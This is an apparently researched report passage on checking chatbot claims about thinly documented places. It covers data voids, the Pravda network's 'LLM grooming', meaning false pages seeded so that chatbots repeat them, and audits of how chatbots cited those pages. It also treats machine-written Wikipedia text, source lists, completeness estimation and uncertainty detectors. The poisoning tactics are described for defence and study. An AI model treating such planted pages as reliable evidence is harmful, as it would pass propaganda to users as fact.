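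An international agency may cover an event more accurately than a local paper under political pressure, but the study does not report how often foreign or local sources were right. Its four language models are older than most of the chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested. The team also left out events with fewer than five mentions in the news database GDELT, so an event as small as the opening of a maternity ward would almost certainly be missing.

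The team also measured how often the same outlets turned up for different questions. It calculated the chance that two outlets, drawn at random from the results for two questions, would be the same, then divided 1 by that chance to get an effective number of outlets. This number is lower when a few outlets dominate. Across all nine countries, Google's figure was 76.5 for local users writing in their own language and 124 for users in the United States writing in English. A verifier tested in English from the United States may therefore draw on a wider range of news outlets during testing than when someone in Peru uses it in Spanish.

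## When the few available sources are false

Suppose a directory wrongly lists the Tolmeru maternity ward as opening in 2016 instead of 2019. If nine pages by people who each knew the facts give 2019, a verifier that follows the majority will disregard the directory. If only a council notice gives 2019, the sources are split one to one, and the verdict may depend on which page ranks higher in the search results. If the notice has gone offline, the verdict depends on the directory alone.

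The table extends this count under three assumptions: each page has a 10% chance of being wrong, errors on different pages are independent, and all the wrong pages give the same year.

| Independent pages | Majority gives the wrong year | Pages tie |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | – |
| 2 | 1% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.8% | – |
| 5 | 0.9% | – |
| 9 | 0.09% | – |

Honest mistakes often differ from each other, so real majorities should do somewhat better than this. Deliberate falsehoods are more likely to match, and far fewer pages are needed to spread them where coverage is thin. It takes ten false pages to outnumber nine accurate ones, but only one if there are no accurate pages. Language models don't simply side with the majority, but a model that receives a single page has nothing to compare it with.

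False pages also make "supported" verdicts less reliable. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims about each place, the verifier found support for 720 true claims about the well-documented place, 240 true claims about the under-documented one, and no false claims. If new pages supported 60 false claims about each place, 8% of the "supported" verdicts would be wrong for the well-documented place and 20% for the under-documented one. Without those pages, the verifier would have left those claims undecided. Shah's tests also suggest that altered evidence does more harm than missing evidence.

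### Data voids

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the name "data void" for them. Poor or manipulative pages can rank high for these searches because they have little competition.

Many voids exist because hardly anyone searches for the subject, so publishers have little reason to write about it. Golebiewski and boyd contrast "basketball" with "underwater basket weaving", which attracts far fewer searches. According to a summary of the 2019 edition of *Data Voids*, most voids are harmless until something sends many people to the same search term, such as breaking news or an unfamiliar phrase in a reporter's story. Manipulators may then publish before anyone else has written about the subject.

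A well-known subject can have a data void for a few days. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it asked wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. Fact-checkers might never investigate a rumor about violence in Tolmeru, so the first false page about it could remain the only page about it.

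### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, concluded that the network was aimed at machines. It cited the small readership, the network's efforts to raise its search rankings, and a speech in which the propagandist John Mark Dougan said that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. Researchers call publishing material to influence AI models "LLM grooming".

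NewsGuard put 15 of the network's false claims to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation. One question was why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. Zelensky had not banned it, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

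A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They entered 13 English prompts four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts per chatbot | 45 | 13 |
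| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two teams disagree much more about how often chatbots repeated false claims than about how often they linked to the network, partly because the teams counted repetition differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard also designed a third of its prompts to produce misinformation. Across the 450 responses in NewsGuard's audit, chatbots debunked the claim in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%.

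Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links mainly to data voids. Five of their prompts came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure details in the network's stories, and three concerned claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. Each prompt received 32 answers. Links appeared in 20 of the 160 answers about obscure details, 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts, and none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims.

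This pattern fits data voids, but the team inferred the voids from the type of prompt and did not report how many good pages a search would have found. Nearly all the links came from Copilot, so they may partly reflect how one product searches. Data voids also explain the links better than they explain the false answers, since only four of the 21 answers supporting a false claim used a link to the network as evidence. About 14 of the 21 came from Gemini, which provided few of the links, if any.

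The team argues against deliberate targeting because an operation aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, while the Pravda network copies almost everything. But copying that widely will also fill voids, whether or not the network aims at them. So NewsGuard could be right about the network's purpose while Alyukov and colleagues are right about when it succeeds. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, likewise argues that finding more pro-Kremlin sources on thinly covered subjects does not contradict NewsGuard.

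The best remedy depends on why the chatbots repeated the false claims. If the models had learned the claims in training, removing the pages from search results would not undo that. If they were relying on the only pages available, a few accurate articles might be enough. In an informal test by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's prompts as false and linked to fact-checkers. That is only two prompts, but by then the chatbots had fact-checks to find.

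### Larger tests in 2026

Greene and Shapiro (2026) argue in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* that earlier audits used too few questions to measure how common the problem is. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When models gave the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time.

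NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also reports surprisingly good results, on 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. These findings are reassuring for subjects that many reporters follow, such as Ukraine, which had more news articles than any other country in Nemkova's comparison of 22. But the Pravda network also has sites aimed at Burkina Faso and Niger, where a false story would face much less competition, so a low error rate on Ukraine is weak evidence of how chatbots would handle falsehoods about those countries.

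Results were much worse when researchers deliberately looked for data voids. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted but mainstream outlets barely covered. Of 128 answers from each model about contested or false claims, 70% of Claude's and 71% of Mistral's repeated the claim. Many of those answers included a warning or a rebuttal, so these figures aren't comparable with Greene and Shapiro's 10%. The share of answers that presented the claim as true works out to about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

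One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to the Global Disinformation Index, it had not, and only sites aligned with Russia covered the claim. Asked eight times, Mistral gave answers that ranged from finding no evidence to presenting the capture as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation.

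News outlets rarely report that a village has *not* changed hands, so if even one page carries a false claim that it has, a checker can rate the claim "supported" instead of "insufficient".

### Machine-written articles in small Wikipedias

People can create false sources without malice. They can use translation software or a chatbot to add articles to a Wikipedia in a language they do not speak, and a small edition may have nobody to correct the mistakes. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to its Wikipedia in two decades. In September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the edition.

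According to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee decided to close the site because most articles were short or unintelligible and machine-generated text was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language. Some of this text came from early Greenlandic translation programs, and newer AI tools had added more. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete it. The committee also cited an apparently negative attitude in Greenland to the project, and said that any remaining content should move to the Incubator, a site for trial editions.

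In Eurac Research's *Greenland*, Mattia Zeba describes a "doom loop" in which such text can damage later models. Wikipedia may be one of the largest bodies of online text in a small language, so developers collect its bad translations as training data. Models then learn the mistakes and produce more bad translations, which people publish online.

Retrieval could also make the same text serve as evidence. Suppose a chatbot wrongly writes that the Tolmeru ward opened in 2016, and someone copies the sentence into a small Wikipedia. A later model learns the date from the article and repeats it to a user, and the verifier retrieves the article and returns "supported". The model and the article agree only because both repeat the first chatbot's mistake. Each step is plausible, although neither Zeba nor the committee measured how often the whole sequence occurs.

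Garbled text is probably less dangerous to a verifier than fluent false text, because it is unlikely to confirm a specific claim. As translation software improves, small editions may contain fewer invented words but more convincing false statements, which would make grammar a poor guide to an article's reliability.

Rules against machine-written text help only if someone can enforce them. In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned using language models to generate or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own writing or translate from other Wikipedias. It has many editors to look for violations, whereas the Greenlandic edition had one active administrator.

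Small Wikipedia editions can still succeed. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) describes how speakers and supporters of Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador, held workshops on editing and on creating new words. To leave the Incubator, the project needed an interface in Nawat and a core group of volunteers. These requirements make it more likely that someone who knows the language will notice a false article, though they don't guarantee accuracy.

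### What source ratings can and cannot stop

Some developers limit the damage from false pages by rating the websites that publish them. NewsGuard added two datasets, its site ratings and a catalogue of false claims, to commercial language models. It reports that the models then gave no false answers to questions about a set of Russian falsehoods, while the ten leading chatbots repeated those falsehoods in one answer out of five. NewsGuard sells such data and ran the test itself. The catalogue also can't help with a rumor about Tolmeru that nobody has added to it.

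The Global Disinformation Index had less success with a list of 191 sites to exclude. Claude's search results included those sites for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly change, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small. The organization also had a commercial reason to hope for a better result, since companies that license its exclusion list help fund it, according to *Global Disinformation Index* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

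NewsGuard says blocking the Pravda network would not be enough, because the network keeps adding new domains and its stories come from other sites that a chatbot could still find. An exclusion list may therefore remove known copies of a false claim but leave the original and the newest copies.

A list of approved sites would keep out new domains, but it would work badly for places with few outlets. If Tolmeru has one newspaper and one community radio site, and neither is rated, a verifier that accepts only rated sites loses all its local evidence. If it accepts unrated sites, it lets in both outlets and any new site that imitates them. The source filter in GlobalLies involves the same trade-off.

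Rating more local outlets would help, but the raters would have to read the outlets' language and know the area well enough to judge their reporting. A single rating for a whole site can also be misleading, because a community radio station may give the clinic's opening hours accurately but be unreliable about the mayor who funds it.

### Counting independent sources

A verifier could instead require two independent sources before returning "supported". This stops a single false page from deciding the verdict, but the verifier then fails to confirm far more true claims in places with few outlets. Suppose a well-documented place has five outlets, each with a 50% chance of reporting a given true fact, and an under-documented place has two, each with a 20% chance. All the outlets decide independently what to report.

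| Evidence required | Well-documented place | Under-documented place |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one source | 97% | 36% |
| At least two sources | 81% | 4% |

The stricter rule prevents the verifier from confirming roughly a sixth of the true claims it could otherwise confirm about the well-documented place, and eight ninths of those about the under-documented one. Under this rule, the verifier could never confirm any claim about a place with only one outlet.

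Counting websites is not enough, because many sites may repeat one source. The Pravda network could supply dozens of pages without adding new evidence. Honest outlets copy too, so if three newspapers print the same agency report, or three directories take their dates from one ministry spreadsheet, a mistake in the source will appear in all three.

Software can look for repeated wording, matching errors, shared ownership and links to the same original. Translation and rewriting make copies harder to recognize. Two reporters who interviewed the clinic's director may also write similar sentences without copying each other. But if both relied entirely on the director, their reports aren't independent, even if the wording differs.

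Tracing a statement's origin, or provenance, can reveal that several reports depend on a single source. For Volnoye, Claude found reports from the Russian outlets Sputnik and TASS, but both cited the defense ministry. Counting them as two supporting sources would miss that both rely on the ministry, which has an obvious interest in the claim.

Provenance shows who made a statement, but not whether it is true. Relying on it may also favor organizations with better websites. A manipulative site can display a date, an author and a list of references, while the Tolmeru council may post an unsigned scan. A verifier that treats complete publication details as a sign of reliability could reject the council's accurate notice and accept the false page.

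## Ways to make checks more reliable where documents are scarce

The easiest improvement is to report missing evidence as missing. A developer who separates "insufficient" verdicts from "refuted" ones can publish a verifier's abstention rate, the share of claims it could not decide, alongside its accuracy for each region. In the earlier illustrative example, the abstention rate would be 16% for the well-documented place and 74% for the under-documented one.

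To compare abstention rates across places, the developer has to assign each test claim to a place and collect enough claims from each. With 100 claims from a country, an abstention rate near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points. A sample of this size is enough to tell a rate of 16% from one of 74%, but not to rank two countries with similar rates.

Finding the test claims may be harder. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 13,462 datasets from research papers on language technology. Thirty-nine of the world's 197 countries had no dataset explicitly tied to them, and 79.2% of the possible pairings of a country with a task, such as question answering, had no dataset. Only 18.2% of the records clearly identified a country, so some of these gaps probably reflect missing documentation rather than missing datasets.

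### Open-world and closed-world assumptions

Database researchers have long studied how to interpret a missing entry. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) surveys the main approaches. A statement missing from a database is false under the closed-world assumption, but its truth is unknown under the open-world assumption. If a database lists Marie Curie as a Polish citizen and has no entry about Australia, a closed-world system answers "no" when asked whether she was Australian, and an open-world system answers "unknown".

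A verifier that counts every unsupported claim as an error is making the closed-world assumption: it treats its whole reference corpus as complete. Making the open-world assumption everywhere is too cautious, because the verifier then can't conclude that someone doesn't work for a company even when it has the full payroll.

The usual compromise is to treat only some parts of the data as complete. A completeness assertion states that a source includes every entry of a certain kind. Suppose the health ministry publishes a list of maternity wards open in 2025 and describes it as complete. If the Tolmeru ward is not on the list, the verifier can reasonably return "refuted" for a claim that the ward was open that year. Without the ministry's assurance, the right verdict is "insufficient". The list's date also matters, since a complete list from 2018 would not include a ward that opened in 2019.

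A published total also helps developers judge how complete a source is. If the ministry reports 120 clinics in a province and an online directory lists 58, the directory includes 48% of them. The developer then knows, before checking any claims, that a clinic's absence from the directory is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

Where nobody has published a total or an assurance of completeness, software can look for indirect signs that a record is complete. One common rule assumes that if a database gives any value for a property, it gives all of them. This is safe for a ward's opening year, which has only one value, but risky for the services a clinic offers. Another rule treats subjects with long Wikipedia articles as fully described, which would not help with a clinic that has no article. Razniewski and colleagues report that combining several such signs predicted completeness well for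 nine of ten properties in two large databases, with people's spouses the exception.

### Estimating how many clinics are missing

Capture–recapture, a method from biology, can estimate a total that nobody has counted. A biologist catches and marks some fish in a pond, releases them, and catches another batch the next day. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish.

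Suppose two sources list 40 and 30 clinics in the province around Tolmeru and share 12. Since 12 of the 30 clinics in the second source (40%) also appear in the first, the first seems to include 40% of all clinics. The estimated total is therefore

N = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together, the sources name 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different clinics, so about 42 are probably missing from both.

This estimate works only if a clinic's presence in one source doesn't change its chance of appearing in the other. If the second source had copied all 30 of its entries from the first, the estimate would be 40 no matter how many clinics existed.

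The estimate can also be wrong when neither source copies from the other. Suppose the province has 200 clinics, 50 in towns and 150 in villages. The first source lists 28 town clinics and 12 village clinics, and the second lists 20 and 10. If the sources are independent within each group, they should share about 11.2 town clinics and 0.8 village clinics, or 12 in total. The estimate is again 100, half the true number, because both sources cover towns better than villages. For under-documented places, where the same clinics tend to be missing from every list, the result is better read as a minimum. If the two sources covered mostly different clinics, such as one listing mostly public clinics and the other mostly private ones, the estimate would be too high.

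*Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* (2019) adapts the method to Wikidata by treating the entries mentioned in each month's edits as a sample. One version divides the number of entries by 1 − f/n, where n is the total number of mentions in the sample and f is the number of entries mentioned only once. If Wikidata had 60 clinics, and 20 of them appeared only once in a sample of 50 mentions, f/n would be 0.4 and the estimated total would be 60/0.6, or 100. According to Razniewski and colleagues, estimators of this kind approached the true total for five of eight classes tested. The estimators assume that editors choose subjects at random from the real world, which is doubtful for village clinics.

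All these methods count clinics, but a verifier needs facts about each clinic. A directory might name every clinic in the province and still give no opening years. To estimate coverage of opening years, a developer could draw 50 clinics at random from the ministry's register and count how many of their opening years the verifier can find.

### Approved sources for Japan

To settle more claims, the verifier needs better sources rather than better coverage estimates. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, show what a carefully chosen set of sources can achieve in a country with many institutions online. Their benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, contains 1,913 claims from language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media.

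Before searching for evidence, the team compiled a list of 1,397 approved internet domains, relying on other institutions to vet the sources. The list included domains with endings that Japan's registry issues only to verified organizations, such as go.jp for the national government. The team added the sites of newspaper publishers' association members and companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, along with sites that Japanese Wikipedia had cited at least twice in articles on subjects such as politics and disasters. It excluded two fact-checking sites so that the verifier could not copy an existing verdict.

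For each claim, a language model wrote one search query. The software took the top 30 results, removed PDFs and pages from unapproved sites, and kept up to ten. Three professional annotators then read the pages and judged the claim. The table gives the number of different pages that the software found and that the annotators used as evidence.

| Source group | Pages found | Pages used as evidence |
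|---|---:|---:|
| Domain endings for verified organizations | 7,931 | 539 |
| 73 media organizations | 610 | 48 |
| 1,029 listed companies | 294 | 8 |
| 322 sites cited by Wikipedia | 1,176 | 72 |

The list's length is a poor measure of its value. Listed companies made up most of the list but supplied about 1% of the pages used as evidence, while national and local government sites supplied 39%.

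The annotators still could not decide 29.2% of the claims, although the search returned candidate pages for all but two of the 1,913. In almost every undecided case, the pages they had approved covered a related subject but did not settle the claim. A developer who counted a claim as covered whenever the search returned a page would have measured 99.9% coverage.

Some of these claims, such as one giving the minute when the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born, probably could not be settled from any public source. A second query or a PDF might have settled others. The annotators also did not use pages behind logins or paywalls. However, a claim counted as decided even if only one of the three annotators found decisive evidence, so a single annotator would probably have left more claims open.

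The three annotators together spent nine minutes checking each claim, at a total cost of about $7.50. At that rate, checking 100 claims from each of 197 countries would cost about $148,000 and take nearly 3,000 hours of work. A large AI company could afford that. The real cost might be quite different, because wages vary and the Japanese annotators did not have to phone anyone or visit an archive.

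Models can misjudge claims even when they have good sources. Niwa and colleagues scored models by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three verdicts and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5.1 scored 0.549 from memory, 0.700 when it had to choose among the candidate pages, and 0.770 when the team supplied the deciding passage. The four smaller Japanese models did much worse when they were also given the full answer containing the claim. One labeled 54% of the claims "supported" when given only the claim, the date and the deciding passage, but 93% when the team added the question and answer. Hiding the rest of the answer is therefore a simple precaution when using small models.

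### What the same list would contain elsewhere

Niwa and colleagues suggest that developers could follow the same procedure in other countries. The steps would still apply, but the result depends on which of a country's institutions are online.

In a country like Tolmeru's, the government might run a dozen websites, several of them out of date. If the domain registry sold every ending to anyone, a site's address would not be evidence of vetting. The press association might have six members with websites, and the stock exchange might list 20 companies that have no reason to mention a maternity ward. Wikipedia's references would add some sites, but many would be foreign because articles about poorer countries cite fewer local sources. The finished list could consist entirely of reputable sites that contain almost nothing about the district.

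The rule against PDFs would do more damage where documents are scarce. It saved the Japanese annotators from reading documents dozens of pages long, and they could usually use web pages instead. If the Tolmeru council publishes its minutes only as PDFs, the rule would exclude all of them.

Another of the benchmark's rules makes a closed-world assumption. If no candidate page reported an event, the annotators marked a claim that it had not happened as supported. They did this for a claim that Japan's weather agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024, which is reasonable because the agency publishes its announcements. The same inference would be unsafe for a claim that the Tolmeru council has not closed the maternity ward, because the council may not post its decisions.

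A developer could start instead with the records that residents and officials already use, such as council minutes, ministry circulars, the archive of a closed newspaper or a clinic's register. Someone has to find and scan them, correct the text and index it under the local spellings of names. The verifier must then search in the language of the records, since an English query would miss them. Some records also need editing before publication, such as a maternity register that could prove when a ward admitted its first patient but contains patients' names.

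Adding records helps only with the kinds of claims they contain. Ten years of council minutes might settle hundreds of claims about budgets and buildings but none about the town's football club. Official records can also be wrong or self-serving, and more documents from the same council do not provide an independent source.

### Signals that need no documents

If no document exists, a developer can still measure how uncertain the model was when it wrote the claim. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of doing this in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*

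The first, sampling consistency, involves asking the model the same question several times with some randomness in its word choice. Facts the model has learned well tend to come out the same each time, while invented details vary. The version in this study, SelfCheckGPT, scores the model's main answer by how closely its wording matches the other samples.

Semantic entropy also uses repeated answers but groups them by meaning, so that "2019" and "It opened in 2019" count as the same answer. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities of the groups, the entropy is

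H = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

Suppose a developer asks a model ten times when the Tolmeru ward opened and gives each answer equal weight. If all ten answers agree, their entropy, H, is 0. If five answers give 2019, three give 2016 and two give 2014, H is 1.03. If all ten give different years, H is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

The third method trains a classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The team recorded these numbers at the first word or word fragment of each answer, noted whether the answer was right, and trained a small neural network to predict errors from the numbers. Another version used the model's attention scores, which measure how strongly it weighs each part of the text. Both versions did better than the sampling methods. They also take little compute to run, because they don't need repeated answers, but they require access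 to the model's internals, which outside auditors of commercial chatbots usually lack.

### Detectors in Bengali and Urdu

The study, which appeared at EACL 2026, used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Three question sets covered capitals, countries and official languages, and two contained multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities. The team measured each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Expressed as a percentage, guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100.

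The table gives the averages for the four models and for the detector that used activations. Changes are relative to English, so a 64% fall from 77% means an accuracy of about 28%. The multiple-choice questions were not available in Urdu.

| Questions | Model accuracy, English | Bengali | Urdu | Detector AUROC, English | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Capitals | 77% | −64% | −66% | 79 | −6% | −11% |
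| Countries | 78% | −64% | −65% | 84 | −2% | −6% |
| Official languages | 81% | −62% | −53% | 83 | −1% | +4% |
| Science | 61% | −31% | – | 80 | −18% | – |
| Humanities | 66% | −36% | – | 79 | −22% | – |

On the first three sets, the detectors' performance fell far less than the models'. This is promising for languages in which models often answer wrongly, because the detectors can still tell many of the wrong answers from right ones.

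The comparison makes the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because AUROC starts at 50 for guessing and accuracy on open questions starts near zero. The detector's margin over guessing fell by about 30% on capitals in Urdu, which is still less than half of the models' loss. The detector has no such advantage on the humanities questions, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. In Bengali, it lost roughly 60% of its margin and the models lost 58% of theirs. The models' losses on the first three sets may also be slightly overstated, because the team marked an answer wrong if it did not contain the expected spelling, and this rule was less reliable outside English.

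Even a detector that works equally well in both languages lets through more errors where the model is less accurate. Suppose it accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then 11% of the accepted answers are wrong if the model is right 77% of the time, and 52% are wrong if the model is right 28% of the time.

The results in the table also depend on training data in each language. When trained only on English answers about capitals, the attention-based detector scored 80 in English but about 56 in Bengali and 52 in Urdu, which is little better than guessing. Even in German, its score fell by 22%. Training on all five languages together raised the scores to 71 in Bengali and 67 in Urdu.

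Each training set contained about 2,000 answers to one type of question. The team could label them automatically because it had translated questions with known answers. Without an answer key, labeling 2,000 answers at the Japanese rate would cost $15,000 for one language and one type of question. The empty pairings in AtlasNLP suggest that most countries have no ready-made data for many tasks.

The study tested less familiar languages but did not test under-documented places. Its first three sets came from facts in Wikipedia, such as the capital of Irion County in Texas. When a Bengali speaker asks about a Texan county, the models handle the language badly, but many English pages describe the county. The models' activations might be less informative about a clinic that never appeared in their training text.

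All of these methods detect uncertainty, so they can miss an error that a model makes consistently. If the only page about the Tolmeru ward in its training text gave the wrong year, 2016, the model might answer "2016" ten times out of ten. Semantic entropy would be zero, and the answer would look as safe as a correct one. The method also can't give the reader a source.

These signals are therefore more useful for deciding what to check first than for giving verdicts. In the earlier example, the verifier left 740 claims about the under-documented place undecided, of which 560 were true and 180 were false. A detector that flagged 70% of the false claims and 30% of the true ones would flag 294 claims. A person who checked only those would find 126 of the false claims while checking about 40% of the undecided ones. These rates are assumptions, and a detector could do much worse on local facts.

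### People with local knowledge

A person in Tolmeru could settle the claim about the maternity ward in an afternoon without relying on web pages. They could phone the clinic, read the date on the plaque, look at the first page of the register or ask a midwife who was there. They would also know that the "new clinic" in a news story is the old one under another name, or that the council often announces projects it never finishes.

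Professional fact-checkers already work this way when they can't find documents. Half of the ten whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said that many automated tools were less reliable outside English, and a Nigerian journalist complained that most tools did not understand African accents. So software is often least useful to human checkers in the places where automated checking most depends on human help.

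Local sources can also be wrong. A midwife may misremember the year, and a clinic director may exaggerate. Some fact-checking organizations reduce this risk by having colleagues review each article. At one interviewee's organization in Poland, everyone on the team must agree before publication. A developer who pays one resident for verdicts would not have this protection, and should at least ask for a photograph or the name of the record.

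### How many fact-checkers there are

The Duke Reporters' Lab's annual count, *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), found 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026. They worked in 116 countries and 70 languages, which leaves about 80 countries with none. The count treats the major bureaus of an international organization as separate projects (Duke Reporters' Lab, *How We Identify Fact-Checkers*), so there are fewer independent organizations than projects.

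*2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) lists 139 projects in Europe at the end of 2024, 66 or 67 in Africa and 38 or 39 in South America. Africa has about twice as many people as Europe, so Europe had roughly four times as many projects per person as Africa. Iran, Cuba, Saudi Arabia and Cambodia each had only one project, so no other local project could check its work.

In 2025, ten projects opened worldwide and more than 30 closed. Most continents lost a handful, which is a larger share of Africa's total than of Europe's. But new projects also started in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan, which were both among the seven countries with the least news coverage in Nemkova's comparison.

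The work can be dangerous. About 80 projects operate in countries that Reporters Without Borders considers particularly hazardous for journalists. Rosie Pioth, who founded Fact-Check Congo, had to leave the Republic of the Congo after receiving threats over an investigation into a 1982 airport bombing.

Even with many more fact-checkers, only a tiny share of what chatbots write could be checked. Many fact-checkers tag their articles with a shared system called ClaimReview, which recorded about 38,000 articles in the first five months of 2025, or roughly 250 a day worldwide. Fact-checkers also choose subjects that matter to many people, such as elections and public health, so few would investigate when one ward opened. Developers would probably need to pay for local checks directly and reserve them for test sets and for claims that could cause serious harm.

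### Who pays for local checking

Many fact-checking organizations are short of money. In February 2026, 141 organizations in 71 countries answered a survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). Of those that described their finances, 22.6% considered themselves sustainable and 76% considered themselves vulnerable or in crisis. In 2025, 38.3% cut full-time staff and 23.4% added some. The survey may understate the problem because organizations that had already closed could not answer.

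About one in seven had an annual budget of $20,000 or less. Annotating JSFactCheckBench alone cost $14,632.

Much of fact-checkers' income has come from Meta, which pays them to review posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta ended this program in the United States in 2025. Meta's average share of the surveyed organizations' revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, leaving grants as the largest source at 46.2%. Grants are also under pressure because the end of the American aid agency USAID reduced spending on media in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. Some organizations have few other sources of revenue. Meta was the main source for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, according to *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026).

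Meta may withdraw further from professional fact-checking. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the company is testing Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, in 16 Latin American countries, where the notes could replace its professional program. Meta's oversight board has warned that the notes are not a sufficient substitute and that replacing fact-checkers could cause real harm.

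Volunteers can bring local knowledge that professionals lack, but early figures suggest that the two groups cover different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. The comparison used only one website, and the notes may have covered false posts that the website had not debunked.

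AI developers have a direct interest in keeping local fact-checkers in business, because any verifier can later retrieve their published fact-checks as evidence. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 96.4% of organizations put none of their fact-checks behind a paywall and 62.8% did not block AI companies' crawlers, but only 2.9% had a formal agreement with an AI company.
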